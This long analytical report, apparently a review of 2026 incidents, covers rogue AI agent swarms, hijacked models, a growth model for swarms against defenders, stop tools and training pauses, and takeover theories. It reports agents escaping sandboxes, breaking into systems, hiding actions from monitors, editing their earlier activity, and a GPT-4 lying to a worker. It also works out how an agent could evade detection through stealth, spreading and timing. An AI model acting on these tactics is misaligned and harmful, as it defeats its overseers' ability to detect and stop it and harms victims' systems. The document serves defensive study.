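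The shortage of chips limits the number of agents more than the number of machines they control. A hijacked television box can flood a website with traffic without running a language model. A few thousand agents could in principle find the security flaws and write the code for a botnet of millions of ordinary devices. The botnet would keep running after the agents had stopped, as Conficker did after its creators lost interest, but it would be no better than Conficker at responding to its opponents. To keep adapting, it would need agents working on it and chips to run them.

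Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, a security-training organisation, told Sabin that agents using a commercial model depend on a company that can monitor them and cut them off. Agents using an open-weight model avoid that control, but somebody has to pay for the computing. Lee called either constraint "a clear leash we've never had on a botnet," because a traditional botnet costs its owner very little to run.

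Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from technology, doubts that companies could keep control of their agents. He told Gulf News that an agent could arrange to run on a cloud provider's hardware, either by paying for it or by hiding from whoever pays, and that the company that made the agent could then no longer switch it off. The cloud provider still could if it knew the agent was there.

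Greg Notch, of the security company Expel, objected that Amodei had not shown how the concept could become reality. Sabin reports that Amodei gave few specifics and seemed to be extrapolating from the Hugging Face attack, in which OpenAI had switched off the agents' safety filters. The criticism is fair, because the agents in that attack got into one company's servers for a weekend, while an internet-wide botnet would also have to find millions of targets, pay for its own computing and survive a worldwide effort to remove it. One can worry about such a swarm without describing every step, but predicting that it is 6 to 12 months away requires some estimate of how quickly agents are improving at the missing steps.

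### Attackers who use other people's models

The constraint Lee describes works only if the attacker has to pay for computing or the provider notices the abuse. Some attackers avoid both by using models that belong to somebody else.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* describes an agent that the security company Symantec captured in the summer of 2026 with a honeypot, a decoy that imitates an unprotected AI service. The agent's makers designed it to run on hijacked models and take up to 100,000 actions without human approval. The owner of the hijacked model pays for the computing, and the attackers have no account of their own that a provider could close. *Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes the agent as recruiting other agents to mine cryptocurrency. Each break-in can supply the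 computing for the next, so cost would do little to limit the attackers.

Models to hijack are not hard to find. Infobae's *Ciberdelincuentes crearon un agente de IA que secuestra servidores para atacar* (2026) reports that two security firms found 175,000 publicly reachable servers running Ollama, a program that lets people run models on their own machines. About half were set up to take automated actions as well as produce text. Ollama does not require a password by default. On 12 June the security company Sysdig saw an attacker use a model exposed in this way to drive an automated hacking tool.

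Symantec's decoy never executed the agent's tools, so the capture shows what the agent's makers intended but not whether it worked. The evidence about how long stolen access lasts is better. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026), which summarises a November report by Google, describes a botnet that used leaked credentials to make millions of requests to language models in about 24 hours before somebody revoked the credentials. In the worst such thefts, the victim's bill reached $1 million before the abuse stopped. So providers and their customers can cut attackers off, as Lee says, but they have to notice the theft first.

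### Damage through a few suppliers

Some experts think a swarm could do serious damage without taking over the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri, of the security company Doppel, told Sabin that persistent swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, and could affect the whole world by compromising just a few widely used software providers. Jack Nelson, of the software company Ivanti, said that thousands of agents making "good enough" decisions at machine speed could be very disruptive. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, told CBS News that he worried less about the whole internet than about an out-of-control AI system causing an industrial disaster.

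This view has more evidence than Amodei's. NotPetya spread through one supplier of accounting software, and CrowdStrike's faulty file reached 8.5 million machines in 78 minutes. AI agents have also begun to reach suppliers. Franzen cites a Reuters report that OpenAI's agents targeted RubyGems, a widely used library of software packages, in May 2026, and that researchers linked the agents to hundreds of malicious packages there. According to Sabin, researchers at the company Calif used AI models to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the messaging app WeChat and spread to the users' contacts without anyone clicking anything.

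Attackers tried the supplier route in October, when they compromised ConnectWise, whose software IT firms use to manage their customers' computers. The Blaze's *Google and FBI warn the public* (2026) quotes an FBI statement that the attackers used ARTEX, an AI-driven tool for testing a network's defences, and tried to log in to the systems of more than 2,250 downstream organisations. The FBI was counting attempts, not successful break-ins. It also says that ARTEX can take an intruder from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. The case is good evidence that AI helps attackers exploit a supplier's position, but because people chose to use the tool, it is weak evidence about what a swarm would do on its own.

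People may well release swarms deliberately. Michael Dalton, who works on security at OpenAI, told a conference that attackers will soon use collectives of agents like those that attacked Hugging Face (Cyber Magazine, 2026). Amodei's scenario depends on agents being misaligned, but a criminal could get much the same result from agents that follow instructions.

### Events up to late November

By late November 2026 no swarm had taken over any large part of the internet, though the period Amodei named would not begin until March. Outages in November at Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the American aviation regulator led to speculation that AI was involved, which the Homeland Security Secretary, Markwayne Mullin, encouraged in a television interview. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* reports that the causes appear to have been a network-capacity problem, a software bug and the installation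 of a router.

Attacks using agents have become faster and need fewer people. Google found a server on which a group of agents compared web applications before and after a patch, worked out what the patch had fixed, then wrote and launched an attack without human involvement. This weakens patching as a countermeasure, because releasing a patch also reveals the flaw to attackers, and owners have less time to install the patch.

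Google found less evidence of persistence. It says the agent tools attackers were using "trade stealth for velocity" and leave traces that make them easier to catch, although it expects them to become stealthier. The server also held a program for removing other attackers' tools from compromised websites. Both defenders and rival criminals would therefore be removing members of a swarm that tried to control the internet.

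### A model of a growing swarm

*Ecology of AI Agents* (Crawley and Tanaka, 2026) examines the conditions under which a swarm would grow faster than people could remove it. The paper borrows its method from ecology and calls the result a toy theory, meant to clarify the question rather than predict what a real swarm would do. The model still supplies some of the structure that Notch found missing from Amodei's argument.

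The population consists of units. A unit is an active AI system that can help to add more units, by stealing access to a model, installing one on a hijacked computer or recruiting an agent that is already running. A copy of a model's weights does not count until it is running and able to help. The model uses these symbols:

- N is the number of units at time t.
- τ is the average time that an attempt to add units takes.
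- q is the probability that an attempt by a single unit succeeds.
- κ is the average number of units that a success adds, per existing member.
- μ is the expected share of existing units that the population loses during an interval of length τ, because defenders remove them, credentials expire or computing budgets run out.

If the units work independently, the population changes according to

τ dN/dt = N(κq − μ).

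Each unit adds κq others per interval on average, and the population loses a share μ. It grows if q is greater than μ/κ and shrinks if q is smaller. The number of units makes no difference, because doubling N doubles both the gains and the losses. (This is the same condition as R > 1 in the section on self-replication, with R = κq/μ.)

If the units cooperate, they make one joint attempt per interval and share what they discover. The probability of success is then p(N), which depends on how many of them there are, and a success adds κN units:

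τ dN/dt = N(κp(N) − μ).

Suppose κ is 2 and μ is 0.4. The critical success probability is then 0.4/2 = 0.2. If p is 0.3, the population grows at a rate of 2 × 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2 per member per interval. If defenders raise μ to 0.8, the rate becomes 0.6 − 0.8 = −0.2 and the population shrinks, even though the agents are as capable as before.

### The population threshold

To work out how p depends on N, Crawley and Tanaka treat breaking into a system as a search through a branching tree of possible actions. Looking one step further ahead multiplies the work by the number of branches, B, but resolves only a fixed fraction of the cases that were still failing. Success therefore rises slowly as the work increases. If N units do N times as much useful work as one, then

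p(N) = 1 − (1 − p_ref)(N/N_ref)^(−β),

where p_ref is the success probability that somebody has measured with N_ref units. The exponent β is the collaboration gain, and each doubling of the population multiplies the remaining chance of failure by 2^(−β).

Setting p(N) equal to μ/κ gives the critical population:

N_crit = N_ref · [(1 − p_ref)/(1 − μ/κ)]^(1/β).

A swarm below a critical size tends to die out, while a larger one grows. Ecologists call this a strong Allee effect, after Warder Allee, who found with a colleague in 1932 that goldfish survived longer in a group than alone.

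In the paper's example, a laboratory tests 16 agents and finds that they succeed 10 per cent of the time. The critical probability is still 0.2, so a population of 16 would die out. With β at 0.035, doubling the population removes only about 2.4 per cent of the chance of failure, but a swarm of more than about 463 of the same agents would grow. So testing a small group is not enough to show that a large one is safe.

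The threshold is extremely sensitive to the other numbers. If defenders raise μ from 0.4 to 0.5, the threshold rises from 463 to about 2,900. If they remove members twice as fast, raising μ from 0.4 to 0.8, it rises to about 1.7 million, which should encourage them. But the agents' developers can undo much of that work, because somewhat better agents lower the threshold sharply. If the 16 agents succeeded 15 per cent of the time instead of 10, the original threshold of 463 would fall to about 90.

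Nobody has measured β for the task that matters. Crawley and Tanaka estimated it from OpenAI's published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. Their estimates range from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did, and give thresholds from about 88 to about 1,800 in the example. Each estimate rests on three data points, which many other curves would also fit, and Crawley and Tanaka say they use the estimates only to check that the model is consistent with OpenAI's results. They also note that OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematics problem.

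The equation also describes an average, which can be misleading when the whole swarm depends on one joint attempt. With κ = 2, μ = 0.4 and p = 0.3 as before, the population is 2.6 times as large after a success and 0.6 times as large after a failure. Over ten intervals the average swarm grows about sixfold, but roughly 65 per cent of swarms end up smaller than they began, because a few that grow very large raise the average. A swarm somewhat above the threshold is therefore more likely to shrink than one would expect from the equation. This is only partly reassuring, since about one in three would still grow.

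### If larger swarms lose more members

Crawley and Tanaka assume that μ stays the same regardless of population size. They acknowledge that a larger population might be easier to detect and suggest replacing μ with a function μ(N), but do not work out the consequences. Hundreds of agents are easier to detect than one, and they also draw more defenders, as when registries around the world joined the effort against Conficker.

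Suppose μ starts at 0.4 and rises by 0.01 for every 1,000 units, so μ(N) = 0.4 + N/100,000. The table keeps the paper's values for the 16 agents and holds κ at 2.

| Units (N) | Success probability p(N) | Growth per member, μ fixed at 0.4 | Growth per member, μ rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.16 | −0.09 | −0.09 |
| 1,000 | 0.22 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| 10,000 | 0.28 | +0.16 | +0.06 |
| 30,000 | 0.31 | +0.22 | −0.08 |

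If μ is fixed, the swarm grows faster as it gets larger. If μ instead rises with the swarm's size, the swarm grows only between about 510 and 19,700 units, and any larger swarm shrinks back to about 19,700. If μ rises ten times as steeply, by 0.1 for every 1,000 units, the swarm shrinks at every size. A swarm can therefore pass the threshold and still stop growing long before it takes over the internet, if people respond more strongly as it grows.

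(The paper does include a variant with a ceiling, in which growth is possible only between about 761 and 2,610 units. There the limit comes from agents getting in one another's way, not from defenders. Crawley and Tanaka point out that it would disappear if the surplus agents could sit idle or form separate groups.)

But μ could also fall as the swarm grows. Suppose a team can remove at most 100 units per interval. That is half of a swarm of 200 but only 1 per cent of a swarm of 10,000. With κ = 2 and a success probability of 0.3, a swarm of N units adds 0.6N units per interval, so it outgrows the team once it has more than about 167 units. This threshold exists even if the agents do not cooperate. Whether μ rises or falls depends on the countermeasure. Removing copies one at a time favours a large swarm unless more people join in, whereas filtering the swarm's traffic does not.

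A chokepoint fits neither pattern. If every unit depends on one stolen credential, the swarm loses no units until the owner cancels the credential, and then it loses them all. Averaging that loss over many intervals would give a modest μ and make the swarm seem able to survive. A swarm with many independent credentials would come closer to the steady losses that the model assumes, which is one reason hijacked models matter to Lee's argument.

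### If computers and credentials run out

The model also keeps κ constant, which means that a success always leads to the same number of new units per member. Thickstun's point about scarce chips is in effect an objection to this assumption. Crawley and Tanaka say that κ should become a function κ(N) if computing power, credentials or agents to recruit become scarce, and that their result holds only until that happens.

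The 175,000 exposed Ollama servers provide a rough example. If κ stayed constant, a swarm of 1,000 that grew at 0.2 per member per interval would reach that number in about 26 intervals, or little more than a day if each interval lasts an hour. But suppose each server can support only one unit and κ falls in proportion as the swarm takes the servers over, so that κ(N) = 2(1 − N/175,000). With p at 0.3 and μ at 0.4, growth stops at about 58,000 units, a third of the servers. If defenders raise μ to 0.5, it stops at about 29,000. Scarcity and removal therefore reinforce each other, and defenders can keep a swarm well below the number of machines available to it.

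The real stock could be smaller, because many of those servers probably can't run a model good enough to break into other systems, and their owners can add passwords. It could also be larger, because a swarm could steal access to commercial models or rent computers with stolen money. The swarm that attacked Hugging Face grew by recruiting agents that OpenAI had launched, so the number it could recruit depended on how many more OpenAI launched.

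### What researchers would have to measure

Crawley and Tanaka want AI companies to increase the size of their swarms gradually, in controlled environments, and to re-estimate the threshold for each new generation of models. They most want measurements of p(N), the rate at which groups of different sizes succeed in adding new units. Tests of exploiting a known flaw or solving a mathematics problem cannot replace these measurements, because a swarm also has to find suitable computers and get working agents onto them.

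Researchers would also need values for κ, τ and μ. To find out whether growth has a ceiling, they would have to measure κ and μ at several population sizes, against defenders who can call for help as they would in a real emergency. They should also record whether the swarm loses its members a few at a time or all at once, since the average doesn't show the difference.

The limited evidence on μ suggests that 0.4 may be too high. If an attempt takes an hour, as copying roughly did in Palisade's experiment, a μ of 0.4 means that the average unit lasts two and a half hours. The stolen credentials in Google's example lasted about 24 hours, even though the botnet using them was making millions of requests, which should have been easy to notice. If units lasted a day on average, μ would be about 0.04. With κ at 1, so that each success adds one unit per member, a swarm would then grow if more than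 about 4 per cent of its attempts succeeded. Palisade's copies succeeded in 6 to 9 per cent of attempts, but on undefended machines chosen by the researchers. Nobody has published a success rate for machines that agents have to find themselves.

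## Plans and tools for stopping AI agents that act without permission

Whether people can shrink a swarm of agents depends on the argument's third premise, that they have the means to stop a harmful system. In the months after the attack on Hugging Face, AI companies, security firms and the American government all introduced new tools or plans for stopping such systems. Most are for agents that somebody is already supposed to be supervising.

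### A guide for developers

On 16 October 2026 three American agencies published ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test highly capable agents. They were the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the National Security Agency, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency. (The guide calls the agents "SI agents". ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* explains that an executive order tells agencies to write "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence".)

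National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* describes in detail the practices for dealing with control incidents, in which an agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and breaks the limits its operator has set. Unlike an ordinary security incident, where a computer system is the target, a control incident originates in the operator's own AI system. The July attack was an ordinary intrusion for Hugging Face and a control incident for OpenAI.

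Before a run starts, developers should give agents as little access as possible, assume that the agents will often find any gap in the controls, rehearse the response to an incident, and have leaders accept the remaining risk. During the run, they should monitor the agents' reasoning, actions and network traffic, and keep the agents away from the monitors. If something goes wrong, the agents involved should be shut down automatically. Developers should also cancel any credentials those agents reached, pause similar agents, and preserve the evidence. They should restart only after checking that the repaired controls work. They should also tell everyone whose systems the agents compromised, even if the agents used those systems only to reach another target.

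Some of this advice addresses mistakes that OpenAI made in July, when it resumed its tests on a rebuilt server and an agent got back on the internet almost at once. The guide recommends replaying the record of an incident to see whether the new controls would have caught it. That would be a weak test on its own, since OpenAI's agents got back online by a different route. The advice on training may matter more. The guide recommends that developers recover without reinforcing the behaviour behind the incident or making it harder to detect next time. OpenAI's training had reinforced that behaviour. The guide also recommends checking an investigation's findings with models from another family. Wijk and colleagues had searched the Hugging Face evidence with one of the two models that carried out the attack.

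In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, Ariel Parnes of the security company Mitiga objects that the guide is for developers, although none of the organisations harmed so far was training or testing an agent at the time. He wants potential victims to monitor the accounts and access tokens that agents use, and to keep the records where an agent cannot alter them. Parnes has a commercial interest in this, but the Hugging Face attack supports his argument, since the victim detected and removed the agents before their developer knew about them.

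### Stop tools and drills

For an agent that runs on somebody's servers, it helps to split the response time T into three parts:

T = T_detect + T_decide + T_stop.

Stopping an AI agent that acts without permission involves three delays: the time until someone notices the harm, the time they take to decide to stop the agent, and the time until the stop takes effect.

On 9 November, OpenAI announced Control Room, a system that can stop models from producing output for any job on its research computers. Raj (2026) reports in *Stopped in 35 secs* that output stops within 35 seconds of the order. If Control Room fails, all of these jobs lose access to the models.

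Thirty-five seconds is very short compared with the 13 hours that the agents attacking Hugging Face needed to gain administrator-level access, but a system that doubled every 8.5 seconds, as Slammer did at first, would still grow about seventeenfold in that time. CIOL's *OpenAI Builds 35-Second Kill Switch for Risky AI Research* points out that the 35 seconds begin only once someone or something has decided to intervene. On 19 July, more than five and a half hours passed between an alert about OpenAI's own systems and the first steps to stop the tests. If responders spent most of that time working out what the alert meant, Control Room would have saved little of it. CIOL adds that OpenAI has published no independent test results and has not said how often it has used the system or how many stops were false alarms.

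Stopping an agent also does not reverse what it has already done. On 18 July one of Anthropic's models sent a made-up tip to the Philadelphia police. According to TechRadar this went undetected for 72 days, by which time even an instant stop would have been too late to help.

Companies that use AI agents can now buy a tool to stop them. Cybernews' *CrowdStrike says it’s now able to shut down rogue AI agents* describes a product that lets a security team terminate an agent, keep it from restarting and block its access to the company's network. Parnes told Cybernews that the hard part is "knowing which one to stop, in time".

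An organisation can test beforehand whether its agents will stop. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* recommends a stand-down drill before agents get access to any system. The organisation tells the agents to stop, then checks that they have lost all access and ceased all activity. The agents should be drilled together, because testing them one at a time can miss what a group will do, as OpenAI learned from the message board. It would also help to rehearse who gives the order, which Knight Capital had not settled in advance.

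### Pauses in training

A developer can also stop the work that produces dangerous agents. OpenAI did this three times between July and September 2026, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) and The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

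| Start | Trigger | What OpenAI paused | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 July | Discovery that agents had compromised its research systems | Reinforcement learning (training by reward) on its newest models for release | After two weeks, but 28 August for the largest run |
| 7 August | Test results suggesting that its coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking ability | Internal activities that did not meet stricter security rules | Once they met the rules |
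| 20 September | A research model's use of a configuration error to reach the internet | Training and internal use of its most capable models | 1 October |

The August pause is unusual among the countermeasures in these cases because it followed a test result rather than an incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August) cites both the Hugging Face attack and the Astra results as signs of growing risk. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the company used the first pause to isolate its training systems better, monitor them more closely and strengthen its alignment training, which is meant to make models behave as their developers intend.

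OpenAI says it "incurred great cost" in making these changes but gives no figure. In Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), experts say the computing for its investigation of the attack alone probably cost between $4 million and $15 million. The Next Web reports that in the week after 7 August, the computing OpenAI gave to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent, but other models took up about 85 per cent of what this freed. Since the computing given to those other models rose by 17.2 per cent, the total must have fallen by only about 2 per cent. Moving computing from the riskiest model to others makes a pause much easier for a company to accept, but it reduces the danger only if the other models are safe to run under the existing controls.

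OpenAI used the September pause to have teams of agents try to break out of its research systems, and they succeeded several times. The Tribune quotes the company's statement that agents escaped their sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet, using previously unknown software flaws and mistakes in OpenAI's settings. The company fixed these before it resumed training. It says it found no route to the internet that agents could trivially exploit while hiding from its monitors, which doesn't rule out routes that are harder to exploit or that the monitors would detect.

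The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in an external pilot review earlier in the year, METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, also found weaknesses, including a way for agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified this.

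Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reports that Anthropic initially said, in mid-August, that its most capable models would not need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its own 186-page report. Axios notes that Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a company that pauses alone risks releasing its models later than its rival.

### The race to patch

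Outside the developers' own systems, defenders still rely heavily on patches. Computer owners had between four weeks and six months to install the patches against Conficker, WannaCry and Slammer before those worms appeared. Agents that turn a new patch into an attack, like those on the server Google found, leave owners much less time.

The Conficker figures show roughly how much defenders lose when attackers need less time after a patch is released. About 30 per cent of Windows computers still lacked the patch some twelve weeks after its release. If owners installed it at a steady rate, the unpatched share halved about every seven weeks. Roughly 67 per cent of machines would then have been unpatched when Conficker appeared, compared with 99 per cent one day after the patch's release. Even if the unpatched share had halved every three days, 79 per cent would still have been unpatched after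 one day. Faster installation therefore helps greatly against attackers who need a month, but does little against those who need a day.

AI also helps defenders find flaws before attackers do. During the September pause, OpenAI's tests found one in Brotli, a data compression tool included in much web software, that could have let attackers run their own code on other people's machines. The Straits Times reports that Brotli's source code had contained a fix since February, but nobody knew then that the error was a security problem, and no new version came out until OpenAI reported it. The fix therefore went unreleased for at least seven months, and writing it better or faster would not have helped users. Once a new version exists, the makers of other programs still have to adopt it and their users have to update, which takes time however quickly an AI found the flaw.

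### Options against an AI that has spread worldwide

If a system is running on machines all over the world, no single organisation can stop it. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), written for the research organisation RAND, examines what the United States could do alone and at short notice. Vermeer assumed an AI that threatened human survival or the continuity of government, a threat serious enough that people might accept enormous collateral damage. He left out local measures such as cutting power to a data centre, which he thought would usually be better when people know which machines to target.

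One option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the ground, where they produce an electromagnetic pulse that can damage electronics. A strong pulse covers a fairly small area, and Vermeer estimates that covering the contiguous United States would take 50 to 100 explosions. Covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150. Nobody knows how much equipment would fail, because ordinary buildings weaken the pulse. A building with metal siding and no windows cuts it to about a tenth of its strength, and data centres may be well shielded too. The pulse would probably do more damage to the power grid, which would harm everyone who depends on it. Other nuclear powers could also mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back. Vermeer concludes that this option may not be viable.

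Shutting down the internet would do less physical damage but would disrupt banking, public safety and much else. Vermeer considers it infeasible to disconnect the internet physically, because it has more than 1,000 exchange points, some 600 undersea cables built or planned, and many private links. Disabling the system that turns domain names into numeric addresses looks easier. Twelve organisations, nine of them American, run its root servers, and if these were shut down, most lookups would probably fail within about a day. But a capable AI could store the numeric addresses and manage without the names. Any shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to coordinate its removal without the internet.

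Vermeer thinks other AI programs would be more likely to work. Some might compete with the rogue AI for computing power, and others might find and delete it. Their owners could let them use whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have to steal its computing power. However, no such programs exist yet, and one strong enough to defeat the rogue AI might itself be hard to control.

*AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) separates incidents in which regaining control is extremely costly from those in which it is impossible. Gruetzemacher argues that, for the impossible ones, people have to invest now in limiting what an AI could attack. He concludes that the existing options are unlikely to be reliable, which makes prevention very important, and that governments should plan together before a crisis.

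These conclusions apply less clearly to weak systems. The drastic measures are more likely to work against a weak system, but they would nearly always do more harm than the system itself. Several of Vermeer's doubts concern a clever opponent that would find its way round a shutdown, which an unintelligent program might not do. Most copies of Conficker, for example, could not have received new instructions without domain names, but switching off the world's domain names would have done more harm than a worm that sends spam.

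Defenders also need to know whose system is attacking them. RAND ran an exercise in which a simulated National Security Council had to respond to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* reports that participants needed to know who was behind the attack before they could shape an international response. Knowing this had a more practical use in July, because only OpenAI could switch off the agents that had attacked Hugging Face.

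### Decisions that people still make

Participants at a May 2026 NIST workshop warned that agent failures may unfold faster than human responders can react (MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map*). One solution is to let software order the stop. The October guide recommends this for the agents involved in an incident, and Control Room accepts stop commands from monitoring programs as well as from people. Mistaken stops do fairly little harm on a research system, since a researcher can restart the job. People still have to decide in advance how suspicious an agent's behavior must be to trigger a stop, as stock exchanges did when they set the thresholds for their circuit breakers.

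Stopping an agent is harder to automate when a mistake could do serious harm. A hospital that relies on agents may want a person to review the decision first, and a government would certainly want that before it cut off the internet. The guide also leaves the decision to restart to people, and advises developers to record why they restarted and what risk they accepted.

OpenAI emailed Services Australia about the Medicare break-in 29 days after recording it, even though notifying a victim requires no technology beyond email.

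## What an agent would need in order to anticipate its defenders

OpenAI took 29 days to send that email, and its agent made no use of the delay. An agent that could anticipate its defenders would have expected such a delay and planned around it. The argument's fourth premise is that weak systems do not do this. Several writers have tried to list the abilities an AI would need to overcome human opposition, and every list includes some form of foresight about that opposition.

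### Four accounts of the abilities required

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave an influential list of six abilities that would help an AI take control of the world. *Superintelligence 8*, part of an online reading guide to the book, summarises them as improving its own intelligence, strategising (achieving distant goals and overcoming opposition), manipulating people, hacking, developing technology and making money. Bostrom calls these abilities superpowers, and an AI has one only if its ability in that area substantially exceeds the combined abilities of the rest of civilisation. In his takeover story, the AI first improves itself and then prepares covertly. It makes a robust long-term plan, pretends to be nice, and escapes from human control if it needs to. It acts openly only after this, perhaps killing people at the outset to remove the opposition.

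*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, sets a less demanding standard. Carlsmith considers systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as hacking or persuasion; they make and carry out plans based on a model of the world; and they have strategic awareness, which means that the model represents with reasonable accuracy what gaining or keeping power over people would bring about. Loosely, a strategically aware system can work out, about as well as a person can, what would happen if it tried to stop people from turning it off, and it uses the answer in its plans. AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go, makes plans but has no strategic awareness, because its model covers only the board.

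Carlsmith also argues that an AI that does not seek power may do a lot of harm, but that the harm is limited by the power it already has, which it will not fight to keep when people try to stop it. He therefore finds it much harder to see how people could fail to contain the problem before it reached an existential scale, such as the disempowerment of all humanity. His argument still allows for a great deal of damage below that scale.

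Baum (2024), in *Assessing the Risk of Takeover Catastrophe from Large Language Models*, used Bostrom's six abilities to assess language models. He added dangerous goals as a seventh characteristic and wrote the risk as a product:

R = P_T(C₁ … C₆) × P_K(C₇)

P_T is the probability that an AI is able to take over, which depends on the six abilities. P_K is the probability that a catastrophic takeover follows if the AI is able to take over. Baum does not specify how the abilities combine, because they help one another in complicated ways. He considers strategising arguably the most important, and defines it as planning for distant goals even against intelligent opposition.

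In July 2024 Baum judged that language models fell well short of what a takeover might need, above all in strategising. As a simple example of poor planning, he cites a test that asked GPT-4 for sentences that still make sense with the words in reverse order. It offered "We need both to survive." He also described models as tools for human hackers that could not yet run operations on their own, but two years later hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face with nobody directing them. Strategising seems to have improved less, judging by METR's findings on stealth and modelling adversaries.

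RAND studied extinction, which is a narrower outcome than takeover. Michael Vermeer, who also wrote the RAND study of electromagnetic pulses and internet shutdowns, describes the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* His team began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, then tried to disprove it using nuclear war, engineered pathogens and a deliberately overheated climate. They concluded that an AI would need four things:

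- an objective of causing extinction
- control of the physical systems that create the threat
- the ability to persuade people to help, and to hide its actions for long enough
- the ability to keep going without people to maintain it.

Of these, only persuasion and concealment require the AI to anticipate defenders. The rest concern its goals, what it can reach and what it can operate without.

Strategic awareness overlaps with the ability to anticipate defenders, but an agent could have one without the other. It might understand that people would try to switch it off, yet not know which team would notice it or how soon. The agents that attacked Hugging Face thought a lot about what a scoring program would check but showed little interest in power.

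### The parts of anticipation

An agent needs several skills to anticipate defenders. Each helps the agent in a different way but also has a drawback that defenders can exploit.

The most basic ability an agent would need is predicting who will notice an action and what they will do about it. An agent that predicts well can choose actions that take longer to detect. But it first has to learn what its defenders record and who reads their alerts, and looking for this information may attract attention. Defenders can keep their plans and monitoring settings where agents cannot read them. They can also plant false information that only an intruder would act on, so that using it sets off an alarm.

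The covert preparation Bostrom describes requires an agent to hold back until everything is ready. An agent that does no visible harm takes longer to detect, but it usually grows more slowly. Waiting is also risky because somebody may patch the flaw the agent relies on, its credentials may expire, or its developer may end the run or replace the model. Defenders can increase these risks by changing credentials and rebuilding machines regularly, even when they suspect nothing.

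An agent can also avoid depending on a single chokepoint, which lowers the removal rate because no one action disables every copy. Suppose an agent has five independent resources, any one of which would keep it running, and defenders have an even chance of finding and cutting off each. They will cut off all five only 3 per cent of the time, but 97 per cent of the time they will find at least one and learn that something is wrong. Spreading out therefore makes an agent harder to remove but easier to discover. If the harm is small enough to tolerate, defenders who have found one resource may do better to watch it for a while and see whether it leads them to the others.

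Replanning after a countermeasure also lowers the removal rate, because defenders cannot repeat what worked the first time. To replan, the agent needs surviving copies, a record of what happened, and a correct explanation of it. Some agents in the Shanghai experiments changed their approach when they saw copies disappear, but one of the agents evicted from Hugging Face decided the service was overloaded and waited for it to recover. Defenders can encourage this mistake by making a block look like an ordinary fault, and can reduce the opportunity to replan by removing everything at once.

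People can speed up an agent's growth by giving it money, computers or access. An agent might also slow defenders' response by persuading them to distrust the evidence or one another. Baum mentions an early test in which GPT-4 asked a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep programs out of websites. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, GPT-4 claimed to be a person with impaired vision. Deceiving one stranger once is far easier than keeping many people cooperative for months, when any of them might report the agent. Defenders can make reporting easy, confirm surprising instructions through a second channel, and decide in advance who may order a shutdown.

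Finally, an agent may be able to time irreversible harm so that all of it happens before defenders respond. In the earlier formula for damage, this harm falls before time T, so countermeasures cannot reduce it. Acting this way reveals the agent and uses up whatever access it had saved. Since defenders cannot react in time, they have to limit the harm in advance, for example with mandatory delays, a second person's approval, or offline backups.

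The agents of 2026 showed traces of several of these skills. One considered hiding a method from the rest of its swarm so that nobody would patch the flaw, and another edited its earlier activity when someone challenged its code. The published investigations describe no agent that combined such moves into a lasting plan against human defenders.

### A fast agent and a hidden one

Hiding helps an agent only if the time it gains makes up for the growth it loses. Suppose two agents each start with one copy, and defenders stop every copy of an agent one day after first noticing it. The fast agent doubles every 12 hours and does not hide, so defenders notice it after four days and stop it after five. By then it has doubled ten times and reached 2¹⁰ = 1,024 copies.

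The hidden agent doubles every five days and needs 50 days to reach the same number. It therefore overtakes the fast one if its detection time is longer than 49 days. In general, the slower agent reaches a larger size if

T_slow / d_slow > T_fast / d_fast,

where T is the response time and d the doubling time.

| Detection time of the hidden agent | Copies when defenders stop it |
|---|---|
| 10 days (the median for intrusions that Air and colleagues used) | about 5 |
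| 49 days | 1,024 |
| 54 days (OpenAI's longest possible delay over the Medicare portal) | 2,048 |
| 84 days (the shortest possible delay for Anthropic's earliest incident) | about 131,000 |

The hidden agent would probably have less time than the delays of 54 and 84 days, because it keeps adding copies that somebody might find. In those incidents, an agent entered a system and left.

The number of copies is a reasonable measure if the agent does all its harm at the end. If each copy does a little harm every day, such as quietly stealing data, the hidden agent catches up when detection takes only about 32 days, because its copies have been at work longer.

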